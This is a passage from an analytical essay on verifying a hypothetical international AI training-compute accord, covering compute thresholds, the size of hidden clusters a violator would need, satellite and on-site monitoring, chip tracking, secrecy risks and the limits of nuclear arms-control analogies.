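This is above the accord's limit. The assumed utilization has little effect on that conclusion, since 30 percent would give 1.1 × 10²⁷ and 50 percent would give 1.9 × 10²⁷. The type of chips and what the owner does with them matter much more.

| Use of the 500-megawatt campus over 90 days | Training compute | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips train one model | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | No. The run crosses the limit after about 59 days |
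| Half the chips train one model and half answer users' questions | 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |
| All the chips answer users' questions | None | Yes |
| Huawei chips at the Horinger ratio all train one model | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, but it would cross the limit after about 145 days |

A campus could have the same buildings and cooling towers whatever its chips were doing, and thermal images would not show whether the chips were being used to train a model or to answer users' questions. Even a monitor who knew that the campus was training a model would still need to know how many chips the run was using and when it had begun.

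The line between training and ordinary use is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce many answers and then train it on the better ones, so much of the work resembles serving customers. The accord would have to specify whether this work counts as training. The 2025 draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a finished model.

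### Why the threshold matters for the search

The same calculation gives the size of the hidden cluster a violator would need. The table assumes 90 days of training at 40 percent utilization and about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, derived from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000.

| Limit on training | H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power | Could satellites recognize the site? |
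|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Yes, it would be among the larger data centers in the world |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | Not reliably |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | No. The equipment could fit into a few shipping containers |

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would not be much of a threat by itself, because it would need about eight years to reach the limit. A violator would have to build a much larger site or connect dozens of small ones. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same cluster could reach the limit in 29 days.

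A lower limit also makes power caps nearly useless as a check on training, because the 500-megawatt campus could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 90 minutes. That may be why the draft treaty's monitoring begins with clusters as small as 16 H100s, which satellites could not find.

### What it would take to check a training limit

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how states could check what AI chips are doing. Their paper, a RAND working paper that has not yet gone through formal peer review, draws on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months and describes six "layers," each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

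- Security features built into the chips record what the chips compute.
- Network taps intercept the data that passes between chips, so that analysts can compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure quantities such as electrical power, and trusted computers check the declared work against the measurements.
- Whistleblower programs encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors interview the people who work on AI.
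- Intelligence agencies collect information by their own means.

The sensors would support a system much like the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Measurements of power use would give an estimate of how much computing a site has done. The owner would declare its training runs and other work. If the declared total fell short of the estimate, the owner would have to explain the difference. A monitor could test the declarations by repeating parts of a run on a small set of computers that both sides trust.

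Much of this equipment does not exist yet, unlike the IAEA's scales and seals. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those who ordered it.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites because shutdown is always an option. If inspectors cannot tell whether a group of chips is being used in compliance, the owner turns the chips off and the inspectors check that they stay off. The draft treaty contains such a rule. Satellites could help enforce it, because a 500-megawatt campus that is supposed to be idle should give off very little heat. A ban on using a large campus at all would therefore be much easier to monitor remotely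 than a limit on how its owner uses it.

### How much the proposals rely on remote monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including all those mentioned so far. Six use satellites, but none relies on remote monitoring alone. Seven call for on-site inspectors, seven call for a register of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections.

Remote methods are only part of the plan in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), which lists satellites, aircraft, electricity monitoring and financial intelligence, but also inspections of data centers and chip factories. Scher and Thiergart cover a wider range of measures, up to a hundred by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, but recommend concentrating on chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance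 Initiative, also combines satellites and aircraft with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices on or near the chips.

Baker and colleagues give satellite images the smallest role of these, listing them among "various less robust mechanisms" that could supplement their six layers. They count national intelligence as a full layer, since a state can often collect it without the other side's permission, but add that outsiders have trouble verifying such evidence. The United States had this problem with the Russian 9M729 missile, when it could not prove its case publicly without exposing its sources.

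Of the eight proposals, the draft treaty most resembles the older arms control agreements. It borrows wording from the ABM Treaty but adds challenge inspections, which the ABM Treaty did not have. It is also the only proposal that would require owners to move their chips into monitored facilities. That would make the search much simpler, because any large group of chips found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its owner was using it for. For the same reason, a missile that was not on the list was evidence of a breach under the US-Soviet treaties.

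According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre's proposal relies on mathematical proofs that a training run took place as declared, and on hardware controls such as a way to switch chips off remotely. It uses neither satellites nor inspectors.

### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Six of the eight proposals would track chips from production onward, partly because a monitor could start from a few factories instead of searching whole countries for suspicious buildings. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because such factories are too large and complex. In the worst case, the parties could halt production.

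Tracking chips also works better than looking for the buildings that house them if the training limit is lowered. A building with 320 chips may look like any other, but inspectors can record each chip as it leaves the factory, whether it is going to a site with 320 chips or 320,000.

Tracking would not account for chips that have already left the factories. If the roughly one million chips without a known owner are about as fast as H100s, a third of them would be enough for a 90-day run at the accord's limit. The search for existing clusters would still matter in the first years, until the old chips wore out or became too slow to be useful.

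China's cooperation would be essential. The draft treaty would halt production at any factory that the parties could not track, and that rule would cover the factories that make Huawei's chips. American policy is giving China a reason to build more of these factories. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy while trying to build their own supply chain. He thought they were many years behind, and Koopmanschap and Barten also expect chip production to stay concentrated in the coming years. But governments may have more factories to inspect if they wait longer.

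A group of ten countries led by the United States took a limited step in November by signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promising to cooperate against the smuggling of AI technology. VOA's list of signatories includes neither Taiwan, where TSMC is based, nor the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. A Chinese spokeswoman responded that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings," so China is unlikely to see a tracking system run by this group as neutral.

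### The risk to secrets

Companies and governments would object that inspectors could steal secrets. The objection is stronger for AI than it was for missiles. Inspectors could measure an SS-20 without acquiring the missile, but a trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who copied them would have the model. A data center may also hold customers' data or do military work. Baker and colleagues accept that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they try to protect models, data and code from theft.

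The seriousness of the risk depends on which rule inspectors are checking. They can count cooling towers, read an electricity meter or find out whether a warehouse contains AI chips without seeing a model. The monitors outside the Votkinsk missile factory worked in a similar way. Inspectors could verify the first three rules of the hypothetical accord mainly through checks of this kind.

The training limit is harder to check because the evidence is in the computing. The parties could analyze sensitive data on computers that both had inspected, and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run had exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP. But each side would have to believe that the taps, sensors and computers contained no hidden means of spying. China would have particular reason to worry about security features built into American chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers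 among the severe problems facing such features.

### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Panda and McKeon warn that nuclear analogies can mislead, and they consider politics a harder obstacle than technology. The hypothetical accord partly supports the first point. A missile silo belongs to the state and has one purpose, while an AI campus usually belongs to a company, serves many customers and may have different chips within three years. If the campus's capacity counted against a treaty limit, so would a lot of civilian work that worries nobody.

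The 2026 talks made the political obstacle plain. Trump believes the United States leads China by at least a year and sees no reason to give up that lead. China has reason to distrust limits proposed by a country that is restricting its access to chips. Better sensors would not change either view. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave important political questions open, such as how the two countries would check each other's enforcement and what they would do about a violation.

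Baker and colleagues reply that political conditions can change quickly after a shock. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, which both led to rapid international cooperation, and suggest that a terrorist attack using AI or a narrowly avoided crisis could do the same. Governments would then have to rely on verification methods that researchers had already tested. The Krasnoyarsk dispute partly supports this reply. American evidence did not end the violation in 1983, but it was available when Soviet priorities changed six years later.

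### More efficient algorithms

A limit on computing power only indirectly limits what AI can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a threshold that stops dangerous models today may not stop them later. Baker and colleagues make the related point that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show whether the rule addresses the danger that led governments to adopt it.

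Suppose, only for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability fell by half every year. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ after

log₂(10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁵) ≈ 6.6 years

If the computation needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. The governments would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep the same models out of reach. A violator would then need a hidden cluster of 3,200 H100-equivalents instead of 320,000, and satellites could no longer reliably find it. More efficient chips would make the building smaller still, and new techniques for training over slow connections would make it easier to divide the work among many sites.

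Some proposals try to slow this process or give warning of it. Both the draft treaty and Scher and Thiergart's list include monitoring where AI researchers work, since a group of specialists who disappear from their usual jobs may be working on a secret project. Governments could also restrict research into more efficient training. This would be even harder to verify than a limit on training, because much of the work needs only a few people and a modest number of computers.

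A limit can be useful despite this objection, since a threshold that works for five years may prevent or delay dangerous systems during that time. But the objection is a good reason not to make the threshold permanent. An AI accord could have a fixed term, like the Interim Agreement of 1972, or require the parties to review the threshold every year.
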